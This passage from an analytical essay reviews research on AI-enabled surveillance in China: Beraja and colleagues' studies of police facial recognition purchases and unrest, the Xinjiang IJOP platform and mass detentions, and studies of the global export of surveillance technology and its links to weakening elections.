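Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the police purchases. A factory closure, for instance, might bring workers into the streets and also bring in emergency money that police spend on equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as what economists call an instrument, a cause of unrest that should affect police purchases only through the unrest itself. A storm can keep people at home, and extreme weather can cause hardship that brings them out to protest. If purchases also rise after unrest that the weather helped to produce, something like a factory closure is a less plausible explanation.

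They started with 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and used LASSO, a statistical procedure, to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. The procedure could also take into account whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, because weather makes little difference when nobody has planned a protest. With this method, the estimated effect of unrest on purchases rose from 0.2 standard deviations to between 0.35 and 0.38.

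The larger figure is less reliable. The procedure behind it divides the data at random, and when Beraja and colleagues repeated it with 100 different random starting points, the median estimate was 0.24. Weather alone also predicted local unrest only weakly, so the method depends heavily on the information about unrest elsewhere. Still, both approaches show that police bought more facial recognition after unrest, and the simpler one gives a believable estimate.

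A year after buying the technology, police departments were also recruiting significantly fewer people and assigning a larger share of them to desk jobs rather than patrols. This is some of the best evidence for Feldstein's argument that software lets a ruler depend on fewer people. It is somewhat hard to reconcile with Xu's finding that security spending rose after the Golden Shield. Possibly the older databases gave officers more people to pursue, while facial recognition replaced some of the monitoring that officers had done themselves. Neither study measured what it cost to monitor one person, so the claim that surveillance has become cheaper still lacks a direct test.

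### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest followed weather that tended to produce it, in places with more and less facial recognition. If the technology works, such weather should produce less unrest where the police have more facial recognition. Comparing overall levels of unrest would be misleading, because police bought facial recognition where there had already been trouble.

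This kind of weather raised unrest less in prefectures with more facial recognition. In a prefecture with an average amount of the technology, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more of it, the same increase raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. Where police had bought both facial recognition and cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without facial recognition did not suppress unrest.

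The result for cameras matters for the technology test because it is at least some evidence that the machine learning itself made a difference. An ordinary camera records a crowd, but an officer still has to identify the people in it, whereas facial recognition can produce names. Xu's study could not separate the effect of AI from that of the databases and cameras around it.

Beraja and colleagues checked several other explanations. AI purchases by schools, hospitals and state banks had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect better government in places that buy a lot of AI. Earlier unrest did not seem to change how people responded to later triggers. Allowing for police hiring left the result almost the same, and local politicians' chances of promotion did not explain it either.

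These checks make the result more believable, but the evidence for it is still weaker than the evidence on purchases. In the simplest version of the analysis, a reduction this large would appear 5% to 10% of the time even if facial recognition had no effect, which is more than many economists would accept. The evidence is stronger when the analysis allows for differences in population. Although no one controlled the weather, the police chose where to install the technology. They may have had other plans for the same places, such as closer contact with neighbourhood informers, that would not appear in procurement records.

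The study offers evidence that facial recognition reduced the jump in unrest when the weather favoured protest, but little evidence that it lowered the usual level of unrest. In average weather, places with more facial recognition had only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, and this difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for population. Limiting surges might be enough for a ruler, since a sudden surge is more dangerous than steady, low-level discontent.

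### From police contracts to better software

The companies gained as well. Beraja and colleagues studied firms that won their first government contract from a public security agency in a place with recent unrest. Over the next two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, such as a visual recognition system for shops, and three or four were for governments.

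One explanation is that the police can offer a company data as well as money. A firm building a system for the police may get access to huge collections of faces and records that it could not gather on its own. Data doesn't get used up, so the firm can use what it learns from police work to improve a product for shops. Three of the four researchers had already studied this in a related paper, *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*. As Beraja and colleagues summarise it, Chinese AI firms that gained access to government data through their contracts went on to produce more commercial software. *AI-tocracy* examines two further questions, whether the contracts strengthened the government and whether the police had bought the systems to control unrest. It also found that firms with police contracts developed more software for storing and managing data, as we would expect if they suddenly had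 much more data to handle.

Winning any government contract might help a company, so Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest. The police contracts still led to about ten more products than the others. After adjusting for the size of the firm and the contract, the difference fell to about four and was no longer statistically clear. The researchers argue that this adjustment goes too far, because a bigger contract is one way police demand helps a firm. That is fair, but it leaves open how much of the benefit comes from police data and how much from the contract's value. When they used the weather to predict where unrest would happen, the difference was again about four products, with stronger statistical support.

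The number of products is also an imperfect measure of progress. Chinese firms have to register new software and major upgrades, so products are easy to count, but the count shows little about their quality. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of these products are small inventions. They also used a machine-learning program to classify products as for governments or businesses, and it was right about 72% of the time. As a separate sign of quality, they found that firms with police contracts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, though very few firms exported.

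Together, the findings suggest a loop. Unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, which gives firms money and data. The firms then produce better software, which the government can use against the next unrest. Avi Goldfarb, a University of Toronto economist quoted in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, called it "a positive feedback loop". Such a loop would undermine an old hope that dictatorships must either loosen their control or fall behind in technology, because government spending on control would also fund innovation.

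Parts of this loop have much better support than others. The study shows that police contracts led to more products, but it doesn't examine whether those products then cost the police less or worked better. Also, if unrest makes police buy facial recognition, and facial recognition reduces unrest, then successful purchases should weaken the demand for more. For the loop to keep growing, police need other reasons to buy, such as fear of future unrest, orders from above or ordinary crime. Public security contracts did rise steadily from 2013, so such reasons probably existed, but the loop doesn't explain them.

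Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. They also accept that a government's habit of seizing property or punishing successful entrepreneurs could outweigh the benefits of its contracts. The effect on innovation does not require a dictatorship, and they give the example of DARPA, the US military research agency whose work helped create the internet.

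The loop includes both deliberate misuse and structural risk. Police who buy facial recognition after a protest plainly want to prevent the next one, so the purchase passes the intent test. An engineer who uses police data to improve a shop's software may have no such aim, but the work could make repression cheaper. If one company refused to take part, another of the thousands of facial recognition firms could probably replace it. The Chinese government can't be replaced in the same way, because its agencies supply the contracts and the data.

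### Less unrest, or less visible unrest?

Measuring unrest through news reports has an obvious weakness. A local government that buys facial recognition may also put more pressure on journalists, so reported unrest could fall even if actual unrest didn't. Beraja and colleagues answer that China has not generally censored news of local unrest very heavily, partly because such reports help Beijing monitor local officials. Their counts were similar to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster. They also got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently. These findings make censorship a less likely explanation, though the last comparison would not detect a local crackdown on news of all three.

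Protesters may also have travelled from prefectures with extensive facial recognition to neighbouring ones, or complained online instead, which would reduce unrest locally but not overall. The researchers checked whether police contracts affected competing firms, but their main analysis has no similar check on whether unrest moved to neighbouring places. Such a check would be useful, and the data are public.

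Rulers can also mistake a lack of protest for support. Dragu and Lupu give the example of Augusto Pinochet, the Chilean dictator who held a referendum on his rule in 1988 because he expected to win. After 15 years of repression, he had few ways of finding out what Chileans thought, and he lost. Digital surveillance might reduce this problem by letting rulers read people's messages, but it could make the problem worse if people learn to censor those messages, as Wright predicted.

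More recently, Chen and Zhan (2025) studied how ordinary people respond to being watched, though they didn't repeat the test in *AI-tocracy*. For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, they ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China, comparing reactions to four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places. In their account, reactions depend on both how intrusive a measure is and whether people realise that the state intends it as a means of control. Dragu and Lupu's model leaves out the possibility that surveillance itself will provoke resistance.

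People often don't know how closely the state watches them. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, point out that authoritarian governments largely conceal intrusive digital control and use propaganda to make it seem normal. They used a survey experiment and 50 interviews to study how people feel when they learn more about this control. Concealment matters for interpreting *AI-tocracy* because people can't be deterred by a system they have never heard of. If few residents knew about the facial recognition, it probably reduced unrest by helping police find organisers rather than by frightening everyone else.

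Where people do know about the surveillance, its effect may wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, argue that surveillance at first makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, because they regulate their own behaviour and watch each other. Over time they get used to it and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. This concerns routine obedience more than protest, but it fits Xu's finding that by 2017 the counties with pilot cameras had no more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but could not tell which.

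The change of leader could also explain the national trend. Xi Jinping came to power in late 2012, shortly before the period that Beraja and colleagues studied. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes much more intense surveillance and censorship under Xi than under his predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. In the example's terms, L may have risen while c fell. Studies that compare Chinese counties or prefectures at the same point in time largely avoid this problem, because every place has the same national leader. For the same reason, they can't show how much of the nationwide increase came from cheaper technology and how much from Xi.

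Comparing countries might help separate the two, but *AI-tocracy* covers only China, which has thousands of facial recognition firms and police forces with money to spend. A poorer autocracy might import the same software but lack the officers to follow up its alerts, including the false ones. The study's unrest data also end in 2020, so it doesn't cover language models, which can help police read messages. These models could make organisers easier to find before a protest begins, which is when Dragu and Lupu expect most of the repression to happen.

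## Who decided on mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and how much did AI matter?

Xinjiang has about 26 million people. Roughly 45% are Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim, and 42% are Han, China's majority group. From 2017, the authorities there held Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities in camps. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites estimates of up to a million people, while the scholar Adrian Zenz, in ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions*, estimates between one and two million. Police chose many of the detainees with help from the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools data on the region's residents.

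Much of the evidence comes from leaks. The China Cables include daily bulletins from the platform, and the Xinjiang Police Files include internal speeches by senior officials. OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office, tried to verify these documents for its assessment of the region. It judged some highly likely to be authentic, could not verify others, and never relied on a leaked document alone. It also interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in facilities across Xinjiang since 2016.

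### From "Strike Hard" to the camps

The plan for a single police database is older than the camps. In July 2009 riots broke out in Xinjiang and hundreds of people died. Three engineers who then worked for the regional government told the Associated Press that officials met in secret afterwards and concluded that police had missed the warning signs because they couldn't identify Uyghurs they regarded as separatists, terrorists or extremists. The police had databases, but nobody had connected them. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that the government then set out to combine records from banks, railways, phone companies and other sources. Officials wanted complete information on every suspect and on their relatives going back three generations.

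In 2014 bombs exploded at a railway station in Urumqi, the regional capital, hours after a visit by Xi Jinping. Xi demanded a crackdown, and in May the central government launched the "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, which it linked to religious extremism and separatism. Nureli Abliz, one of the three engineers, recalled that officials again decided they had not been watching Uyghurs closely enough. By December, local authorities had reportedly started handing out a list of 75 signs of religious extremism, including big beards on young and middle-aged men, and suddenly giving up drinking and smoking.

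Landasoft, a Shanghai company, then signed software contracts with Xinjiang police in autumn 2015. In March 2016 the state-owned military contractor CETC announced it had won a government contract for a program to collate data on people's everyday behaviour and predict terrorism. So the authorities had written down what counted as suspicious, and had started buying a system to look for it, before Chen Quanguo became the region's party secretary later in 2016.

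Chen brought the "convenience police station", a small street-corner post, with him from Tibet. In a speech to party officials in late 2016, he passed on "Xi Jinping's Overall Work Goals for Southern Xinjiang" and repeated Xi's call to "show no mercy". The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Innovating Repression*, a summary of research on how the camps developed, treats the speech as proof that Beijing wanted the crackdown.

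Evidence about the detentions themselves comes from several levels of government. In June 2018 China's minister of public security, Zhao Kezhi, gave an internal speech that Zenz reads as showing that Xi knew about the "re-education" campaign and actively supported it. In the same speech, Zhao praised the regional party committee's work since 2016 with Chen as its "squad leader". Below Chen, the regional security chief Zhu Hailun handwrote instructions on the platform's bulletins, telling local party secretaries and police to carry out checks. At the lowest level, six former officers and administrators told the Associated Press that officials issued arrest quotas.

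Much of the public evidence on Xi's personal role comes through Zenz, who works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an American anti-communist organisation. ChinaFile acknowledges that Zhao's speech is hard to corroborate fully, but a summary on a local government website repeats some of its key phrases, and a speech Chen gave three days later makes many of the same points. Zhu's handwritten orders come from a separate leak. It is also hard to see how a regional leader could have detained so many people for so long without Beijing's approval.

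By the single-actor test, replacing Chen might have changed methods such as the police posts, but probably not the decision to crack down. A different decision by Xi and the central leadership could have prevented most of what followed.

### How the platform flagged people

Officials used a phone app to send information to the IJOP and receive orders from it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it to see which tasks it assigned to officers. The researchers never logged in to the central system, and its workings remain largely unknown.

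The platform's data came partly from machines. Cameras, some with facial recognition, filmed public places, and "wifi sniffers" recorded the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints, people showed an identity card and walked through a "data door" that secretly read their phones' codes. Drivers had to swipe identity cards to buy petrol. The platform also drew on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries.

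Officials typed in the rest during home visits, street checks and interviews in the camps. The app prompted them to enter a person's height, blood type, political affiliation, religious status and bank account. It also listed 36 types of people for special attention. Some had obvious links to security, such as relatives of people who had blown themselves up. Others were people who avoided the front door, stopped using a smartphone, had too many children or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm".

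The platform then searched these records for anything classed as irregular. It alerted officers if someone other than the registered owner bought petrol for a car, if a phone or identity card disappeared from the records, or if a relative got a new phone number. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports that at least 4,122 people had used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times in under two years.

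An officer then had to investigate. For high electricity use, the app displayed the meter reading and the dates, and the officer chose an explanation from a menu: farming, renovation, new appliances, or tools with "no reasonable domestic use". If there was no explanation, the person counted as suspicious. The officer also recorded whether the police should investigate further.

*China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) ordered local officials to check people one by one and report within three days. Officials were to send anyone they could not yet clear of suspicion to "concentrated training" for further screening. People who had done nothing wrong could therefore lose their freedom because an official could not rule out wrongdoing.

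The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

| What happened after the check | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
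| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |

The bulletin has no category for people whom officers checked and cleared. Even if officers cleared all 419 people not counted in the four outcomes, that would be fewer than 2 in 100. The second row doesn't seem to reflect leniency, because the bulletin lists as problems that some people had moved away, some were using other people's documents, and some had died while others still used their papers, and it includes an instruction to officials to keep looking.

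Some checks did little more than confirm that the platform had flagged someone. Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, found that it had listed her because she had visited her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss first assumed it was a mistake, but when he saw her name in the system, he told her she would end up in the camps, and she did.

### Rules or machine learning?

Machine learning helped identify people at checkpoints through facial recognition. The app used software from the Chinese company Face++ to check whether a person matched the photo on an identity card. Cameras with AI could probably also track a car once an officer had entered its colour, number plate and picture.

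Much of the flagging seems to have been simpler. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform appeared to work through conditional statements ("if a, then b"). For example, if the driver is not the registered owner, then the driver should be investigated. Counting how often someone has opened and closed an account needs only an ordinary database query. The risk scores that administrators often used were also basic. According to Kang, people started with 100 points and lost some for growing a beard, for being between 15 and 55, or just for being Uyghur.

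It is unclear whether "unusual" electricity use meant use above a fixed limit or a pattern flagged by a statistical model. Researchers connected to CETC and the Xinjiang police had published work on predicting how threatening people were from their electricity use. In 2017 CETC set up a laboratory in Urumqi with police researchers, and Human Rights Watch thought its aim was to predict people's everyday life and resistance. The laboratory is evidence of what the police wanted, but it doesn't establish what the platform could already do in June 2017.

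The technology test therefore shows that linked computer databases mattered a great deal, while machine learning probably mattered much less. Checkpoints could still have read identity cards and phones without facial recognition, and most of the known rules would have produced the same names. But it would have been close to impossible to compare the petrol, phone and power records of millions of people every day without linked databases.

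The system also made mistakes. A former police officer found that cameras often misidentified people when he checked their cards, and Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that police could release hundreds of people wrongly rated high-risk. These count as accidents in the sense used here. Better software would have spared some victims but would not have changed the policy. According to Abliz, officials thought it better "to grab thousands of innocents" than to let one criminal escape.

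### How much labour did it take?

Xinjiang's authorities bought surveillance software and also hired far more people, although Feldstein predicted that such software would let rulers depend on fewer. They recruited nearly 100,000 officers, about one for every 260 residents, to knock on doors and collect names, fingerprints and face scans. According to Zhao's speech, Xinjiang had 7,629 convenience police stations, about one for every 3,400 residents.

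Officials from outside the police did much of the surveillance. From 2014 the government sent 200,000 of them to regularly visit people at home. In December 2017 it sent more than a million to spend a week living in mostly rural homes, and from early 2018 officials stayed for at least five days every two months. The government presents these visits as a way to build ethnic unity, and says that since 2016 about 1.1 million officials have befriended some 1.6 million residents through them. Families told OHCHR that they could not refuse. One woman, whose husband was in a camp, said the visitors ate with the family, told her children that their father had "bad ideas" and watched them all day.

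Those 1.1 million officials equal about 4% of Xinjiang's population, while the Stasi's informers, by Feldstein's account, equalled 1% of East Germany's. The comparison is rough, because the visitors were not secret informers and stayed only part of the time. But Xinjiang also had informants. Neighbours reported on each other, and officials put a teacher called Kalbinur Sidik in charge of collecting information about everyone in her building.

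Software gave these workers more to do, because each alert required another visit. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the platform that their eyes were red. Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could sustain this much labour, though it thought they might later automate some of the data collection.

The software also helped superiors control the people doing the work. The app recorded officers' locations when they submitted information and scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. Officials from ethnic minorities had particular reason to obey, since the authorities also detained those they suspected of disloyalty. Liu Yuliang, a civil servant, described being sent to the home of a young police officer who had forced many people into the camps and whom the system had now flagged for detention. Liu was too frightened to object.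 The rulers still relied on a huge workforce but could watch it much more closely, which is a different answer to the principal-agent problem from the one Feldstein expected.

Technology may have contributed most by making control selective. Under Mao Zedong, police could detain anyone found outside the place where they were registered to live. Human Rights Watch argues that the checkpoints and the platform allow a similar degree of control but restrict some people more than others, so that most workers can still move around as the economy requires. A man named Alim, for instance, could go out freely for a week after police released him from detention, until an alarm sounded as he entered a shopping centre. Police told him that they updated the list every day and that he should stay away from public places. Such selective control resembles Wright's prediction that AI would let governments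 repress people without giving up economic growth, although ordinary databases could do much of the sorting.

None of this shows that watching a person had become cheap. One of the few published cost figures comes from Jiangsu, in eastern China. Police there had more than a dozen cameras around the house of a farming family who wanted to petition Beijing about their land, and received the family's train and hotel bookings. Even so, police had spent about $37,000 on stopping the family's "abnormal petitioning", according to criminal charges sent to the father in 2025.

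### Why did Beijing do it?

The Chinese government says it was fighting terrorism. Its white papers report thousands of attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and the end of 2016 and describe the camps as "vocational education and training centres". The government says courts punish serious crimes, while the centres offer leniency and rehabilitation to people who committed minor offences. It also says there have been no terrorist incidents in Xinjiang since 2016. Xinjiang's government told the Associated Press that it respects privacy, targets no ethnic group and uses technology that Western countries use too. China rejected the UN assessment, saying it "distorts China's laws and policies" (WorldECR, 2022).

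The violence was real, although the government controls information about it so tightly that its scale and causes are hard to establish. The number of people detained is harder to reconcile with the official account. The government says it arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019. In a single week of June 2017, officials in four prefectures sent more people than that to "education and training". The law does not clearly distinguish serious cases from minor ones, which is how the government might describe these people. It also does not clearly say how long someone can be held or what they must do to be released.

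Even if Xinjiang has had no attacks since 2016, that cannot show that the camps were necessary, because police posts, checkpoints, passport confiscations and mass detentions all expanded at about the same time.

In a 2020 paper on preventive repression in Xinjiang, the political scientists Greitens, Lee and Yazici treat the fear of terrorism as a real cause without accepting the government's account. They attribute the harsher strategy partly to Chinese leaders' growing worry about Uyghurs' contact with militant groups abroad. Some Uyghurs had joined armed groups in Syria and Afghanistan, which caused concern well beyond China. This worry would help explain the timing of the harsher strategy and why the platform tracked foreign travel so closely. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) identified 1,535 people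 from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

Fear of foreign militants explains much less about why the authorities were interested in people who avoided their front door or had too many children. Human Rights Watch concluded that many, if not most, of the behaviours in the app had no clear connection with terrorism, and that collecting information against genuine extremists did not seem to be a central goal. *Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide?* (2020), a reply to the three political scientists, objects that a researcher's choice of label affects which facts seem significant. Detaining thousands of harmless people in the camps looks like a mistake if the campaign was badly targeted counterterrorism, but looks deliberate if the aim was to break up Uyghur religious and cultural life.

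Zenz (2022) calculates that the authorities detained more than 12% of Uyghur adults in 2017 and 2018. He suggests that officials descended into "political paranoia" and greatly exaggerated the danger, which would explain how sincere fear could lead to a campaign against a whole population. The intent test gives a fairly clear result whether or not the fear was sincere. Even leaders who believed they were preventing terrorism chose mass detention as the means, so the repression was not a side effect.

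Technology may also have made the leaders more ambitious. Once officials can search everyone's records, they might consider screening a whole population instead of following a few hundred suspects. Companies encouraged the idea. In an August 2009 pamphlet that mentioned the Xinjiang riots, IBM promised Chinese officials they could "prevent problems before they happen". In April 2015 Landasoft exhibited software in Xinjiang that it said could be used to detain extremists before they caused trouble. A former police official from the region told the Associated Press that China had not had such systems before and that the concepts "all came from the West".

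The order of events is evidence against treating technology as the main cause. After the violence of 2009 and 2014, officials decided they needed to watch Uyghurs more closely, and then bought the tools. Long before that, China's rulers had monitored people through residence permits, work units and secret political files. In the earlier example of the ruler and the citizen, the cost of monitoring (c) may have fallen, but it was clearly not low with so many officers and visitors. The government went ahead anyway, which suggests that its estimate of the danger had risen sharply. Technology probably made the campaign larger and more systematic, but a government this determined would almost certainly have carried out severe repression without it.

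### The companies that supplied it

The sources give different accounts of who built the platform. Procurement notices found by Human Rights Watch list a CETC subsidiary as the supplier, and the app came from another company that CETC owned at the time. The camera maker Hikvision won a contract in 2017 to supply equipment. Leaked emails obtained by the Associated Press show that Landasoft's software powered the platform. These companies may well have supplied different parts of one large system.

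Landasoft had sold IBM's police analysis software, i2, to police in Xinjiang, and it copied i2 to make its own product. "The platform is developed based on i2," a Landasoft project manager wrote. Xinjiang's systems also ran on Oracle and Microsoft databases and VMware cloud software. Engineers called this foreign software irreplaceable because it performed well and worked with existing systems. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras, including those in Xinjiang, until the US imposed sanctions.

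Some companies used ethnicity as a selling point. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm advertised an AI-powered laptop with "all-race recognition" on Dell's official account on WeChat, the Chinese social media app. Until August 2025 the American company Thermo Fisher marketed DNA kits to Chinese police as designed for the Chinese population, including Uyghurs and Tibetans. A camera that estimates ethnicity could help police single out passers-by who haven't shown documents. Calculating the risk scores did not require such a camera, because Chinese identity cards already state the holder's ethnicity.

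The companies deny wrongdoing. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record that anyone sold i2 to Xinjiang's police. It says that if older systems are being abused, "the misuse is entirely outside of IBM's control" and that it did not contemplate such misuse decades ago. IBM may not have foreseen the camps, but its 2009 pamphlet weakens that defence, because in it IBM offered the technology to Chinese officials as a way to keep order after riots in Xinjiang.

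According to IBM's dates, Landasoft signed its contracts with the Xinjiang police the year after IBM ended the partnership. The project continued after one supplier withdrew, which is what the single-actor test would predict in a market with many sellers. American companies as a group may have been harder to replace. Valentin Weber, the researcher who described China's police command centres, told the Associated Press that at first "everything was built on American tech" and that China's own capability was "close to zero". Chinese firms have since built on that technology and replaced some of it.

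### What is known about the system now

There is much less evidence about the platform after 2018, the year of Zhao's speech. Some of the people it helped to detain were moved from the camps to prisons. A former detainee testified that one camp transferred more than 66% of its inmates to prisons in 2019.

The equipment stayed in use. Dell and VMware sold cloud software and storage to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, and to organizations there that supplied police with data, as late as 2022. Across China, contracts to maintain older American software and hardware were still common in 2025. That year, Xinjiang's government said it uses surveillance technology against terrorism and crime. Kang reported the same year that vast numbers of people in Xinjiang and Tibet still faced travel restrictions. None of this shows whether police still apply the 2017 rules or have replaced them with learned models.

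Liu Yuliang resigned and went home to eastern China, where he noticed workers installing new cameras and checkpoints. He believes every Chinese city is copying the Xinjiang model. Human Rights Watch found, more narrowly, that police elsewhere in China were planning and building systems with similar basic designs, but that Xinjiang's were particularly intrusive.

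## Do exported surveillance systems spread authoritarian rule?

Surveillance companies also sell abroad, so a government that could not build a system like Xinjiang's may be able to buy parts of one. Wright and Feldstein both expected authoritarian governments to do so. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2019) was one of the first attempts to find out which governments were using these systems and who had supplied them.

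### Counting the countries that use AI surveillance

Feldstein's index covers 176 countries and records whether public sources document AI surveillance by each government. He found "smart city" or "safe city" platforms, which send data from cameras and other sensors to a command centre, in 56 countries. He found facial recognition in 64 countries and "smart policing", such as software that predicts crime, in 52. At least 75 countries had one or more of the three.

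Democracies used AI surveillance systems at least as often as autocracies. Feldstein found them in 51% of advanced democracies, 41% of weaker democracies, 41% of autocracies that hold some kind of contested election and 37% of closed autocracies. He concluded that regime type was a poor predictor of adoption. Military spending predicted it better. Of the 50 countries that spent most on their armed forces, 40 had AI surveillance, compared with 35 of the other 126. As Feldstein notes, big military spenders also tend to have stronger economies and more technical capacity, which may be the real reason more of them have AI surveillance.

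The index records only whether a country uses AI surveillance, so China and France count equally. The evidence for France includes a showcase system that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, gave to the northern town of Valenciennes. The index also doesn't separate lawful surveillance from abuse. Most of its sources date from 2017 to 2019, so it can't show what changed after a government bought a system. Feldstein's one full-time researcher and some volunteers relied on public sources, which probably made surveillance easier to find in countries with a free press. That could explain part of the democracies' lead in the index.

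IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that the index misjudges how much more China uses these tools than Western democracies do. IPVM also found basic errors about which companies mattered in which countries. Feldstein revised some parts in response.

Sheena Greitens, one of the political scientists who studied Xinjiang, made a separate, stricter count of Chinese systems in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020). She counted only platforms that combined and analysed data for the police, so a city that had merely bought Chinese cameras did not qualify. She still found such platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. Adoption had little correlation with democracy. Countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt the platforms.

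### Who sells to whom

Beraja, Kao and colleagues counted deals instead of countries in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They started with the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography, then searched for foreign sales by every company those sources named and by 2,878 surveillance firms in a financial database. The April 2025 version covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China had the most, with 250 deals, or about 15% of the total, followed by the United States with 215.

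For most of the analysis, they used the 100 largest economies and divided them by Polity score, which rates political regimes from −10 to 10. A country with a score of at least 7 counts as a mature democracy. The others count as weak democracies or autocracies. (The text sometimes describes this second group as scoring below 6, but the tables use 7.)

| Average number of deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | 48 mature democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
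|---|---|---|
| From all sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many import deals as weak democracies and autocracies. But China was the supplier in about 9% of the mature democracies' deals, compared with about 26% of the deals in weak democracies and autocracies.

Rich countries buy more of most things, so raw counts partly measure wealth. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of goods linked to other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For each category, they checked whether one country sold anything to another, adjusting for the size of both economies and the distance between them. In the other categories, China was about as likely as other exporters to trade with a given country. In surveillance AI, it was about 47 percentage points more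 likely to have a deal than this comparison would predict.

The same method gives a more modest result about demand. Weak democracies and autocracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import other advanced technology from a given country, but only about half a point less likely to import surveillance AI. They were therefore more likely to import surveillance AI than their imports of other advanced technology would suggest, but not more likely than mature democracies.

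The link to regime type is much stronger in China's exports. Relative to its other advanced exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. None of China's other advanced exports showed this pattern, and neither did American sales of surveillance AI. This doesn't really contradict Feldstein and Greitens, who found that regime type did little to predict whether a country had these systems, because regime type can still affect which seller a government chooses.

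Restrictions by American companies, which might have left dictators to buy from China instead, don't explain the pattern. Three of the 23 American firms in the data had announced restrictions of some kind, beginning with Microsoft in 2018, but American sales leaned further towards mature democracies before 2018 than after. The AI data could also miss sales to embarrassing customers, because they come largely from company announcements, while the figures for other technologies come from official trade statistics. Leaving out American sales made little difference to the comparisons between China and the rest of the world, but European or Israeli firms could also have kept sales quiet.

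### Purchases in years of unrest

If governments buy these systems to control their opponents, they should buy more when opponents are active. Beraja and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, using the same news database of unrest as in *AI-tocracy*. In weak democracies and autocracies, a one standard deviation increase in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal in the same year. The lower estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Imports had not been rising before the unrest and were back to normal a year later.

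Mature democracies showed no such increase, and neither did imports of China's other advanced technologies. This makes it less likely that unrest just coincided with a general rise in trade. Imports of American surveillance AI showed no clear increase either, but those estimates are positive and too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for Chinese surveillance AI.

Yearly data can't show whether a deal came before or after protests in the same year. Governments also buy large systems slowly, so a contract signed in the year of a riot may have been under negotiation long before it. The quarterly data on Chinese police purchases showed the order of events much more clearly.

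### Do imports weaken institutions?

Beraja and colleagues next looked at how elections had changed in 46 weak democracies and autocracies between 2005–2007 and the end of the 2010s. Their index combines questions such as whether the opposition could run, whether the media favoured the government, whether the election was peaceful and whether foreign monitors attended. Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest had larger declines in this index. One standard deviation more of these imports went with a fall of 0.5 to 0.7 points, which is large given that the index's standard deviation among such countries is only 0.6.

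The index measures some of the unrest as well as the government's response to it. The score for peaceful elections fell most clearly, but riots and protests after an election lower that score, so a country with a lot of unrest might do badly on it whatever it imported. The researchers adjust for total unrest, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The score for fair elections, which includes whether the government barred or harassed its opponents, showed no clear change in this comparison but fell in a second analysis that followed countries year by year. When the researchers counted only smart city deals, where governments are the explicit buyers, the long-run decline was much smaller and no longer statistically clear.

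Even a solid correlation between surveillance imports and democratic decline would have two possible explanations. The systems might help a government weaken elections, or a government already tightening its control might seek them out. Beraja and colleagues favour a version of the second, writing that imports and decline "may be joint outcomes of regimes’ move towards greater political control".

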